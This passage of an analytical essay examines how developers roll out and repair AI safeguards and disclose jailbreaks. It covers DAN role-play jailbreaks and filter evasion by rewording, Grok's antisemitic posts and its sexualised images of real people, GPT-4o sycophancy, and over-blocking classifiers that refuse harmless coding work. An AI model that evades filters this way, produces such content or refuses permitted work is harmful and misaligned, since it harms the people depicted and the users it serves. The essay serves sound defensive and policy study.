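- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

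Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. But the company had not made compliance with that section a condition of release.

A safeguard update could fail in the same way. Customers usually prefer a classifier that blocks less, so an A/B test based on their ratings would favour a weak one. The small release protects users only if the developer measures the right things and leaves enough time to act on the results.

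### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions

A system prompt edit can change a model's behaviour within minutes without retraining, so it needs the same controls as a new classifier. Two incidents at xAI in 2025 show what can happen without them, though both, like the GPT-4o update, concerned general behaviour rather than the repair of a jailbreak.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorised and said whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process.

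xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. A second unauthorised change within three months suggests that xAI had not properly fixed the problem after the first.

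In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. xAI apologised on X and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, not the underlying language model. For 16 hours, that code had given the bot outdated instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending "politically correct" people. Grok then echoed extremist posts. xAI said it had removed the outdated code and restructured the system.

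The May controls were meant to stop an employee from skipping review. They protected less against old instructions returning through another part of the software, because people reading the approved prompt on GitHub cannot see what else the live system adds to it. Developers should therefore record the full text that reaches the model and automatically compare it with the approved version.

### When a severe jailbreak shortens the steps

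Every day of a gradual rollout leaves some accounts with the old safeguard. Suppose a developer releases a repair to 1% of accounts for one day, 10% for two days and 50% for two days before giving it to everyone. The accounts still unprotected add up to the equivalent of 3.8 days with no repair at all:

0.99 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 ≈ 3.8.

An attacker with several accounts can use whichever one still has the old safeguard, so the true exposure may be close to the full five days.

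If the jailbreak is severe, the developer can shorten the rollout to two hours at 10% and four hours at 50%. It can replace the silent run by replaying stored conversations from the past few days through the new classifier. A normal rollout might start with customers who tolerate faults, but an urgent one should start with the higher-risk accounts, meaning new ones and those that have already set off warnings.

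Anthropic used account age in this way against distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. From 1 September 2026, new accounts could no longer edit some parts of earlier conversations. Existing accounts kept the feature until later models, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, so the restriction probably affects mainly them at first and disrupts few established customers. But a distiller who had created accounts before the change could continue, so the method would be too weak for a jailbreak that is already causing serious harm.

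A compressed rollout mainly risks disrupting ordinary work. The repair that accompanied Fable 5's return on 1 July 2026 gives some idea of how much disruption a repair can cause. According to the blog rentierdigital, a benchmark project called BridgeMind tested the model before its suspension and again the day after its return. The model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and its score for refactoring, or reorganising code, fell from 73.6 to 38.4. Of 12 TypeScript debugging tasks, 9 went to the weaker Opus 4.8.

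These figures are rough. With 12 tasks, the true share sent to Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. BridgeMind also scored the rerouted tasks as zero, whereas a customer would have received an answer from Opus 4.8. But the result is consistent with Anthropic's warning that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests. A silent run on a few days of coding traffic should reveal an effect this large. The developer might still deploy the update, but it would know about the additional false flags and could warn customers.

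### One model on several services

A safeguard update may reach the developer's own products and the cloud companies that resell its model at different times. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August 2026. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* listed Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as still "to follow", and this wording remained after Anthropic revised other parts of the page in September. The company may have forgotten to correct it, but a cloud customer could not tell which classifier applied.

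That delay was inconvenient but not dangerous, because the cloud services kept the stricter version. But when an update closes a jailbreak, the last service to install it stays exposed in the meantime, and attackers will move there. Anthropic avoided this problem in July by restoring Fable 5 on its own products first and on the clouds later. A developer whose model is still running everywhere needs an agreement with each reseller on how quickly the reseller will install urgent safeguards, and a way to disable the affected feature if the reseller cannot install them in time.

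The same block can also affect customers differently depending on the service they use. In June 2026, customers of Anthropic's own API could have a blocked request retried automatically on a weaker model. Those on Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry had to build the retry into their own software, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Comparing false positives between services is therefore misleading unless the developer counts blocked requests separately from requests that never got an answer.

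Published terms on billing for blocked requests can conflict. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it does not charge for requests blocked before Fable 5 begins to answer. Customers do pay for such blocks in three categories, including biology, under Anthropic's September rules, which apply on every platform. One of these statements is presumably out of date.

### Changes behind an unchanged model name

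A new safeguard can break software that business customers have built and tested around a model, even though the model's name stays the same. Fable 5 refusals arrive through the programming interface as normal responses, not errors, and may contain no text. A program that checks only for errors could treat an empty answer as a finished job. AWS advises customers to handle refusals as a primary response path, because Fable 5 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models.

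One block can also affect later requests in the same conversation. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker Opus model until the user switches back. For business customers who use automatic fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but a count of blocks then understates how many requests the weaker model handles. Some conversations may stay on the weaker model for a while after Anthropic withdraws a bad classifier.

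Customers can reduce the uncertainty by naming their own fallback models instead of accepting Anthropic's default, which may change. The classifier that triggers the fallback can still change, and a developer has good reason not to let customers stay on an old version, since anyone using a known jailbreak would choose that version. The developer could instead label each response with a dated safeguard version. A customer whose software suddenly failed could then check whether the safeguards had changed that day, and a researcher could state exactly which version a jailbreak worked against.

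### What to tell users and business customers

When Fable 5's cyber or biology classifiers block a request in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. Users can turn off automatic switching and edit the request instead. Anthropic explains that the classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user didn't write may cause a block. Without that explanation, someone with an innocent question about a document would have little idea what to change.

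Business customers receive the category of the refusal, such as cyber or biology, and the name of the model that answered. This lets them count blocks by subject and report a sudden rise. It also gives attackers some help, because they learn which classifier stopped them.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that limited the model's help with developing frontier AI models. The company estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Within days, after criticism, Anthropic called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made the blocks visible. It warned Fortune that users might see more false positives as a result.

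The reversal was right even though the safeguard affected few requests. A customer who doesn't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer may blame their own code or rely on a poor result. Customers also can't report false positives they can't see, so the developer's estimate of how rarely they occur goes unchecked.

For each significant update, a developer should give business customers the date, the products and resellers affected, the kinds of harmless work likely to be disrupted, and a way to report problems. For an urgent repair, this notice can come at the same time as the change. The notice need not describe the jailbreak. A sentence such as "We have tightened checks on some debugging requests" gives a programmer enough information to investigate a failure without revealing how the old technique worked.

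### Reducing Fable 5's false positives after launch

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards several times in its first three months, usually without changing the model's name.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| Mid-June | Hidden blocks on AI development made visible | More false positives expected |
| 1 July | New cyber classifier | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases, more harmless coding flagged |
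| 6–7 August | Rewritten biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | New cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

The launch figure comes from Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks.

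The two large reductions are hard to interpret without the underlying counts. In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it described the same number as a fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Only the first measure includes correct blocks, so the two figures would normally differ.

The 60% figure has a similar problem, because Anthropic describes it both as a fall in false positives and as a fall in all cyber interventions per session. Part of the improvement also came from the policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, rather than from a more accurate classifier.

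Anthropic measured the reduction against the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5, which presumably included July's stricter classifier, so the reduction since launch may be smaller. For example, if that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150 for a fixed amount of coding, a 60% cut would bring them to 60, only 40% below the launch level. The system card confirms that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

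A developer that loosens a safeguard should use the same steps as one that tightens it, but with different reasons to halt. Customers quickly complain about a classifier that blocks too much, but hardly anyone reports one that has begun to let harmful requests through. The developer has to look for these failures itself by running attack prompts against the new version and reading a sample of the requests that only the old version would have blocked.

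## What happens when the first repair is incomplete

A developer that looks for failures after an update will usually find some, because attackers reword their prompts or move to a part of the product the update did not cover. It then has to decide whether to keep repairing the system while people use it, or to withdraw the affected feature or the whole model. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all faced this decision over very different kinds of harm.

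### ChatGPT's role-play jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began sharing prompts that told it to play a character with no rules. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now". For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared over the following year on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks and grouped these by similar wording into 131 families.

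The researchers first found a DAN prompt on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared in other forums a month later and kept appearing until 11 October. Most families of prompts were small and lasted 42 days on average, while the large ones lasted 208. People probably kept adapting the prompts that worked and dropped the rest. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days.

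Some Discord users asked each other not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A developer that watched only public forums would have learned of those prompts months after they appeared on Discord.

To measure how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues combined five from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred the model from answering. They asked each question five times and repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

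| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered with no jailbreak | Answered with an average jailbreak prompt | Answered with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June version did almost nothing against these prompts. The November version stopped most of them, and using an old jailbreak prompt now got fewer answers than simply asking the question. The model even refused to work out 1 + 1 when the sum was inside one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The results suggest that this safeguard detected the jailbreak prompts themselves, largely regardless of the question inside them.

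Rewording a prompt can easily get it past a filter of that kind. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the best prompts, the highest success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. They usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt, and four or fewer for the most effective ones. Three prompts from the smaller families also worked more than 80% of the time unchanged, perhaps because OpenAI had never come across them.

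Still, the repair remained partly effective. None of the rewording methods raised the average success rate above 38.8%, well below the 68.5% recorded in March. People who copied a prompt from a website and gave up when it failed would have noticed a large difference.

It is less clear what ended the spread of DAN. Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching was responsible, but the last DAN prompt they found is older than the November version, and the June version had barely affected such prompts. Users may have moved on to more elaborate characters. The ChatGPT website may also have had safeguards missing from the versions the researchers tested, which were the ones OpenAI offered to programmers.

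### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, X users started asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok complied without any jailbreak. NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Under Fire* gives an estimated peak of 6,700 fake intimate images an hour. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which users spread on X.

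The first limit came on 9 January 2026, when Grok began replying to users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. X holds subscribers' card details, so in theory it could identify anyone who misused the feature. But subscribers could still make the same images, and experts, regulators and victims told Fortune (2026) that the limit did not solve the problem.

The limit also covered less than Grok's message implied. Ars Technica's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* confirmed The Verge's finding that people without a subscription could still edit images on X. The company seemed to have restricted only requests made in public replies to Grok. TechSpot pointed out that the separate Grok app remained open to everyone.

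A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) noted a visible fall in explicit images after the change. Some of that fall may have come from people switching to the app, which does not publish the images it makes.

In mid-January, X said that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This limit applied worldwide and to all users, including subscribers. X also blocked users from generating new images of real people in such clothing, but only in places where this is illegal, according to DW. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* makes the same distinction between the worldwide limit on editing and the location-based limit on generation.

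Testers got past these limits almost at once. Matthews (2026) reports that staff at The Verge could still use Grok to undress people in photographs on 15 January. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a nonprofit research group, uploaded a photograph to the standalone Grok website, asked for the person to be shown in a bikini, and got that image. X's announcement had not mentioned the standalone website. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, has since confirmed in an update on its investigation of X that xAI restricted images of real people on the standalone service too, after Ofcom raised the matter in January.

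Nine Reuters reporters ran the most systematic public test, sending Grok prompts after X had announced the new limits. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that Grok still sexualised people when the reporters said that the subjects did not consent. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a later round. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated.

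The success rate fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds, but with so few prompts the drop could be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, which is more informative because it shows that xAI's competitors already had safeguards that could do what X had promised.

In April, NBC News found dozens of new sexualised images of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. NewsX reported that users were by then relying on particular wordings and sequences of steps to get them. That suggests the limits had at least made the images harder to produce than in December, when a plain request was enough.

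In June, WIRED examined Grok's standalone website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of celebrities and a US politician among a few hundred public links, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Grok.com hides the date of each image, so some may predate the January limits, but others had appeared on X only days before. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. The images were deleted after WIRED asked about them, which helped the people depicted but did not stop anyone from making more.

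In July, the AI security company Mindgard found a different weakness in Grok. A simple prompt produced images of nude women or bloody body parts, though it contained no request for either. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes the finding, which concerned sexual and violent images in general rather than alterations of someone's photograph. A filter that looks for explicit requests would miss such a prompt, so Grok's developer would also have to check the finished image.

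By October, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had also blocked people with UK internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic images on standalone Grok. The block helps protect children, as Ofcom had requested. It does less for the people in the photographs, because someone in another country can still make a sexual image of a person in Britain if the other safeguards fail.

Neither of the main European investigations has concluded. Ofcom finished gathering evidence on X and began deciding in October whether the company had broken the law. Ofcom could not investigate how the standalone service creates illegal images, because the UK's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. The European Commission's case was still open on 3 December, the same week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

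Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new ban. EU law already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, yet X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She thinks the company removed safeguards or never built them because it wanted speed, edginess and market value. X would presumably dispute that, but the refusals by competing systems make it hard to blame the limits of the technology.

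### Fable 5's suspension and return

Earlier sections have described parts of what happened to Fable 5. The whole sequence took just over three weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 9–12 June | US officials learn that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, and suspends them for everyone |
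| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to Anthropic's own products worldwide |

Separately from the Amazon report, a security news site reported on 11 June that a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator had got past Fable 5's safeguards by combining methods. @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される* (2026) relayed the claim four days later and added that no use of the model in an attack had been confirmed. Anthropic had not responded to the details at that point. At the end of June, it put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in its "minor" category, without discussing individual cases.

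Officials have cited national security and vouched for their source, but have published little else about their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's calls to Washington came directly before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own, though one source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

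One can reasonably argue for acting quickly. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, and officials had heard that researchers at several companies had jailbroken it within three days of its release. They could not know whether a technique that had found a few simple flaws would also unlock the model's most dangerous abilities. If it did, each day of delay would have given attackers a tool they could not get elsewhere.

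The form of the order is harder to defend because it restricted people by nationality. An American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to check its customers' citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls to regulate access to an AI model in this way, which may explain why it suited the problem poorly. Officials used a power designed to keep technology from foreigners because they had no established power to make a company repair a safeguard.

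Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

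The two accounts differ on how much warning the company had. CNAS implies that Anthropic had a chance to act and did not take it. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both could be accurate if officials had mentioned a jailbreak without saying how seriously they took it. Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass, but public reports do not establish what either side asked for in those calls.

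Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* sided with Anthropic on the main question, calling the jailbreak minor at most and the US response outsized, though it admitted knowing little about the specifics. It also criticized Anthropic because Amodei had relayed early users' descriptions of Mythos as a kind of cyberweapon, and the government then treated Mythos as one. It added that the company was using the dispute to propose rules for the whole industry and preferred the softer word "bypass" to "jailbreak".

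Others objected to the safeguards themselves. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described Fable 5's filters in launch week as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. The repair made them stricter still, although users had already complained about the first version, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted.

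### What the 99% figure leaves out

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It did not say how many attempts it made, on how many programs, or how often the old safeguards had blocked the same technique. Without that earlier rate, outsiders cannot tell how much the classifier improved on the old safeguards. The figure also excludes reworded prompts, like those that defeated OpenAI's November 2023 filter.

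Anthropic adds that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. If so, the remaining failures of this one technique do little harm. An outside tester would need to see a sample of those answers to confirm this claim.

The 99% figure is also of little use as a measure of wider safety. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the classifier prevented very little harm while blocking more of programmers' requests. If the government was right that the threat was serious, blocking one technique would not have been enough to remove it, because another technique could still reach the same dangerous abilities. In either case, the figure cannot explain why it was safe to bring the model back on 1 July. CAISI's tests of the complete safeguards are better evidence, but the public knows of them mainly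 through Anthropic's one-sentence summary.

Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which covers much of what Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak to get in June. This policy change fits Anthropic's account better than the government's, but Anthropic made the decision itself and could have misjudged the risk both times.

There seems to be no public report of a serious jailbreak of the repaired Fable 5. FAR.AI tested the model in July, after its return, and found no universal jailbreak, but the tests did not target the new classifier. Researchers who report a cyber jailbreak through Anthropic's programme must also agree with the company on when to publish. A few months without a public report are therefore weak evidence that the repair has held.

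### Tests for continuing or withdrawing

Whether a developer keeps repairing a system that people are using should depend on how much harder each repair makes attacks, whether the new failures are variants of the old ones, how severe the remaining harm is, and whether users know that the repair is partial.

**The attacker's cost.** Suppose that a technique costs *D* to find or adapt, that each attempt costs *c*, and that each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected cost of one success is then

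*D* + *c*/*p*.

An attacker will use whichever technique takes the least effort. A repair that blocks one technique therefore raises the effort an attack takes no further than that of the next easiest technique.

For example, if a prompt is free to copy, costs 10 cents to try and works half the time, a success costs 20 cents on average. If a repair cuts the success rate to 1%, the cost rises to $10, or 50 times as much. But if spending $2 on rewording produces a version that works 40% of the time, a success costs $2.25, about 11 times the original cost. Once someone posts the reworded version, *D* drops to zero and the cost falls to 25 cents, close to the original 20.

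To measure this, the developer should give testers of similar skill the same goal before and after the repair, let them use any technique, and compare the time and money they need. Retesting only the technique from the original report measures *p* for that technique and misses the ones that take less time or money.

If the new failures are rewordings of the old attack, the developer needs more varied training examples or a different design. If the same request works in another app, the repair doesn't cover that app, and no retraining will solve that. A technique that shares nothing with the earlier ones is in some ways a better sign, because attackers had to invent it. If two repairs in a row fail against variants of the same attack, a third repair of the same kind will probably fail too.

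A safeguard that stops 90% of attempts may be good enough when each remaining success produces a rude poem, but not when each one injures somebody. It also matters whether the attacker needs many successes, as in an attack on a company's network, or only one, as with a fake nude photograph.

The developer should judge an incomplete repair by what the next jailbreak might make possible as well as by what the last one did. Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help with biology that they could not get elsewhere, so the model's other safeguards remain just as important after a minor cyber jailbreak.

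People can protect themselves from a partial repair only if they know it is partial. A business that knows might keep its own filter in place, and a school might wait before giving pupils access. If the harm falls on people who do not use the product, as it did with Grok, they also need to know so that they can look for images of themselves and report them.

The table applies these tests to the three cases.

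| Test | ChatGPT, 2023 | Grok, 2026 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did repairs raise the attacker's cost? | Barely by June; by November, from copying a prompt to rewording it a few times | Hardly at first, since free routes stayed open; somewhat by April | Yes for the reported technique, unknown for others |
| Were new failures variants of old ones? | Mostly | Mostly the same requests, reworded or made in another part of the product | No public examples |
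| How severe was the remaining harm? | Usually low, since the models were weak | High for each person depicted | Low on the published evidence, but the underlying model is very capable |
| Did users know the repair was partial? | No, OpenAI did not announce the safeguard | No, X announced limits without naming the gaps | Largely, though without measurements for variants or false positives |

OpenAI was right to keep ChatGPT running. Its first repairs were poor, but the model already answered about two in five of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak. Many of those questions concerned subjects such as political campaigning and legal advice. Withdrawing ChatGPT would have taken a useful product from millions of people and prevented little harm. OpenAI could have told users that its new filter caught little beyond known prompts. Admitting this would hardly have hurt the company, since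 anyone who reworded a prompt could find out within minutes.

xAI should have taken Grok's image editing offline by 15 January. Two rounds of limits had failed within a week, the same simple requests still worked, and every success hurt a real person, in some cases a child. xAI could have kept the rest of Grok running and blocked edits to any photograph of a person, on X and everywhere else, until outside testers could no longer get sexualised images from it. People who wanted to brighten a family photograph would have had to use another tool for a few weeks. Waiting did not obviously help the company either. According to Clubic, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock market listing.

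Fable 5 is the hardest case to judge. Officials could reasonably have asked for a pause of a few days while an independent party checked whether the technique gave access to the model's strongest abilities. Anthropic had comparisons with other public models by the evening of 12 June, and repeating them would not have taken long. Unless the government had evidence it has not made public, a suspension of almost three weeks was disproportionate to a technique that mainly exposed flaws other models could also find.

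As a milder option, Anthropic could also have had Opus 4.8 handle all requests to examine code for security flaws until the new classifier was ready, since Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to it. Security teams would have had a weaker assistant for a time, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. The company might have avoided the order if it had offered this during its calls with officials, though nobody outside those calls can know whether the officials would have accepted.

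A developer should set its limits before a crisis, because during one it may expect each repair to be the last. It might commit to switching off a feature that can directly harm people if independent testers still succeed in more than 5% of attempts after the second repair, and to restoring it only after different testers have tried and failed. The right percentage depends on the harm. A written limit of this kind would have applied to Grok after Reuters' first round of tests, when more than four in five prompts still worked.

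## Whom to tell about a jailbreak, and when to publish it

Whether or not a repair works, the developer and the researcher who found the jailbreak must each decide who else to tell. Each can reveal any or all of the jailbreak's existence, its severity, the method behind it, and a working prompt. All of these can help defenders, but the method and the prompt help attackers most.

### What each audience needs

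The order below suits most jailbreaks, although a government should hear at the same time as the developer if people are already in danger.

| Audience | What it needs | Main risk of telling it |
|---|---|---|
| The affected developer | Everything, including working prompts | It ignores the report or delays the repair |
| Other developers whose models share the weakness | The method, and prompts to test with | A leak before everyone has a repair |
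| Governments | Existence, severity, signs of use, and prompts for agencies that run tests | A leak, or a response out of proportion to the danger |
| Business customers | Existence, affected products, and what to do until the repair arrives | The notice becomes public |
| The public | Existence, severity and how far the repair has got | Attackers learn what to look for |

Other developers need the method so they can test it on their own models, where the original prompt may fail while a slightly different one works. A developer has little commercial reason to warn them, since a warning reveals its own failure and helps a competitor, but some have done so anyway. Anthropic said that it briefed other AI developers before it published its 2024 research on "many-shot" jailbreaking, which exploits models' ability to read very long prompts. It also wrote, in an undated statement titled *Reporting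 structure for vulnerabilities*, that it was piloting a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them.

Governments can do things that developers cannot, such as warning hospitals or banks that a new kind of attack is likely. They need to know what the jailbreak makes possible and whether anyone is using it, but they rarely need the prompt. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" quickly when it identifies significant jailbreaks, and to show government partners its reports on misuse before publishing them. It did not define "significant" or set a deadline. The order against Fable 5 suggests that an early notice should include a severity estimate and the evidence for it, because officials who are told only that a jailbreak exists have to guess how severe it is.

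Telling one government about a jailbreak does not inform the others. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had privileged access to the model and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, did not have that access, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a disclose.io bulletin for security researchers.

A business customer may want to add its own filter or switch off a feature until the repair arrives. But a large developer has so many business customers that a message to all of them will soon be public. The developer should therefore send them only what it would post on its website, and contact the few in immediate danger separately.

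Every additional recipient of working jailbreak prompts makes a leak more likely. If ten organisations each have an independent 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Sending the prompts only to people who will run them reduces this risk, and everyone else can still get a warning.

### How an embargo works

In coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the company, and neither makes it public until an agreed date. This period is called the embargo. The company writes and releases a patch, then one or both of them publish an advisory that explains the flaw and usually credits the researcher. Because the researcher can publish when the embargo ends even if the company has done nothing, the deadline gives the company a reason to act and the researcher a reason to wait.

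Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, according to AI Frontiers, and researchers could still share their findings privately with other affected parties. A longer embargo gives slow companies more time, but it also gives other people more time to find the same flaw. If someone else finds it once every 100 days on average, the chance that this happens during an embargo of *T* days is

1 − e^(−*T*/100).

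That is about 26% for a 30-day embargo and 59% for a 90-day one. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it cut its own deadline for serious software flaws from 90 days to 30.

Embargoes become harder to manage when a flaw affects several companies. The security company Wiz found a weakness, which it named GhostApproval, in six AI coding assistants. A malicious code repository could trick the user into approving changes to files that the assistant should not have touched. Wiz had made the weakness public by July 2026. According to *Policy Pulse*, Amazon, Cursor and Google had repaired their products by then, and Augment and Windsurf were still working on theirs. Anthropic disputed that the behaviour was a vulnerability, though it had added warnings about it nine days before Wiz's report arrived. No single publication date would have suited all six companies, even though this was an ordinary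 software flaw that engineers could correct in code.

### Why jailbreaks strain the practice

A single jailbreak can affect several companies, because developers train their models in similar ways. If five developers receive a report and each independently has an 80% chance of finishing a repair within 30 days, the chance that all five finish in time is only about 33%. Waiting for the slowest developer delays telling the other four's customers about the problem, while publishing on schedule exposes the slowest developer's model before it is repaired. If the technique also works on an open-weight model, somebody will always be running an unrepaired copy. A confidentiality agreement with one developer can also prevent the researcher from telling the other four.

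It is also unclear when the embargo should end. A software embargo can end when the patch is available, but a jailbreak may never be fully repaired. If the developer insists on secrecy until then, the secrecy could be permanent. I think the researcher and developer should agree on a calendar date and a test, for example that the new safeguards block held-out variants of the jailbreak at an agreed rate. The researcher could publish a general description when the system passes the test or when the date arrives, whichever comes first. A biological jailbreak should also have a date, though it could be much later.

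Publishing a jailbreak after its repair can also do more damage than publishing a software flaw after its patch. When Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's November 2023 filter, small changes to old jailbreak prompts got many of them past it, so anyone with a published prompt had most of what they needed for the next attack.

A developer that hosts its own model can update every customer's safeguards within days, apart from any delay at the cloud companies that resell it. Owners of ordinary software may take months to install a patch, and attackers use that time to study the patch and attack people who don't have it yet. Researchers therefore have less reason to delay publication after a hosted model is repaired than after a patch is released for ordinary software.

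### The case for publishing

The oldest argument for publishing is that companies repair flaws faster when they know the public will find out. Pliny the Liberator began publishing his techniques after several companies ignored his private warnings, according to a *Time* article described in Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). His account is easy to believe, because Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when he privately reported a universal jailbreak to xAI. But public pressure helps only if the developer can do something about the problem. If the repair takes a year of research, publishing the technique after a month gives attackers eleven months to use it.

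Publication also lets other people build defences. The rapid response experiments showed that a classifier can learn a lot from one example of an attack, so a shared prompt is valuable to every developer with the same weakness. Private sharing would provide most of this benefit if the researcher could reach everyone who needs the information, but that is often impossible. In *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a researcher on the forum LessWrong reports having a jailbreak that worked on several developers' models, sharing it from September 2025 with every affected developer they could contact, and inviting the rest to get in touch. Small companies that build products on other people's models would be even harder to reach one by one.

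The public also has an interest in knowing how well safeguards work. If nobody publishes jailbreaks, customers and legislators have only the developer's description of its own product. This is a reason to publish how often safeguards fail, how severe the failures are and how long repairs take, but not the prompts themselves, since a legislator learns little from the wording of an attack.

### The case for withholding

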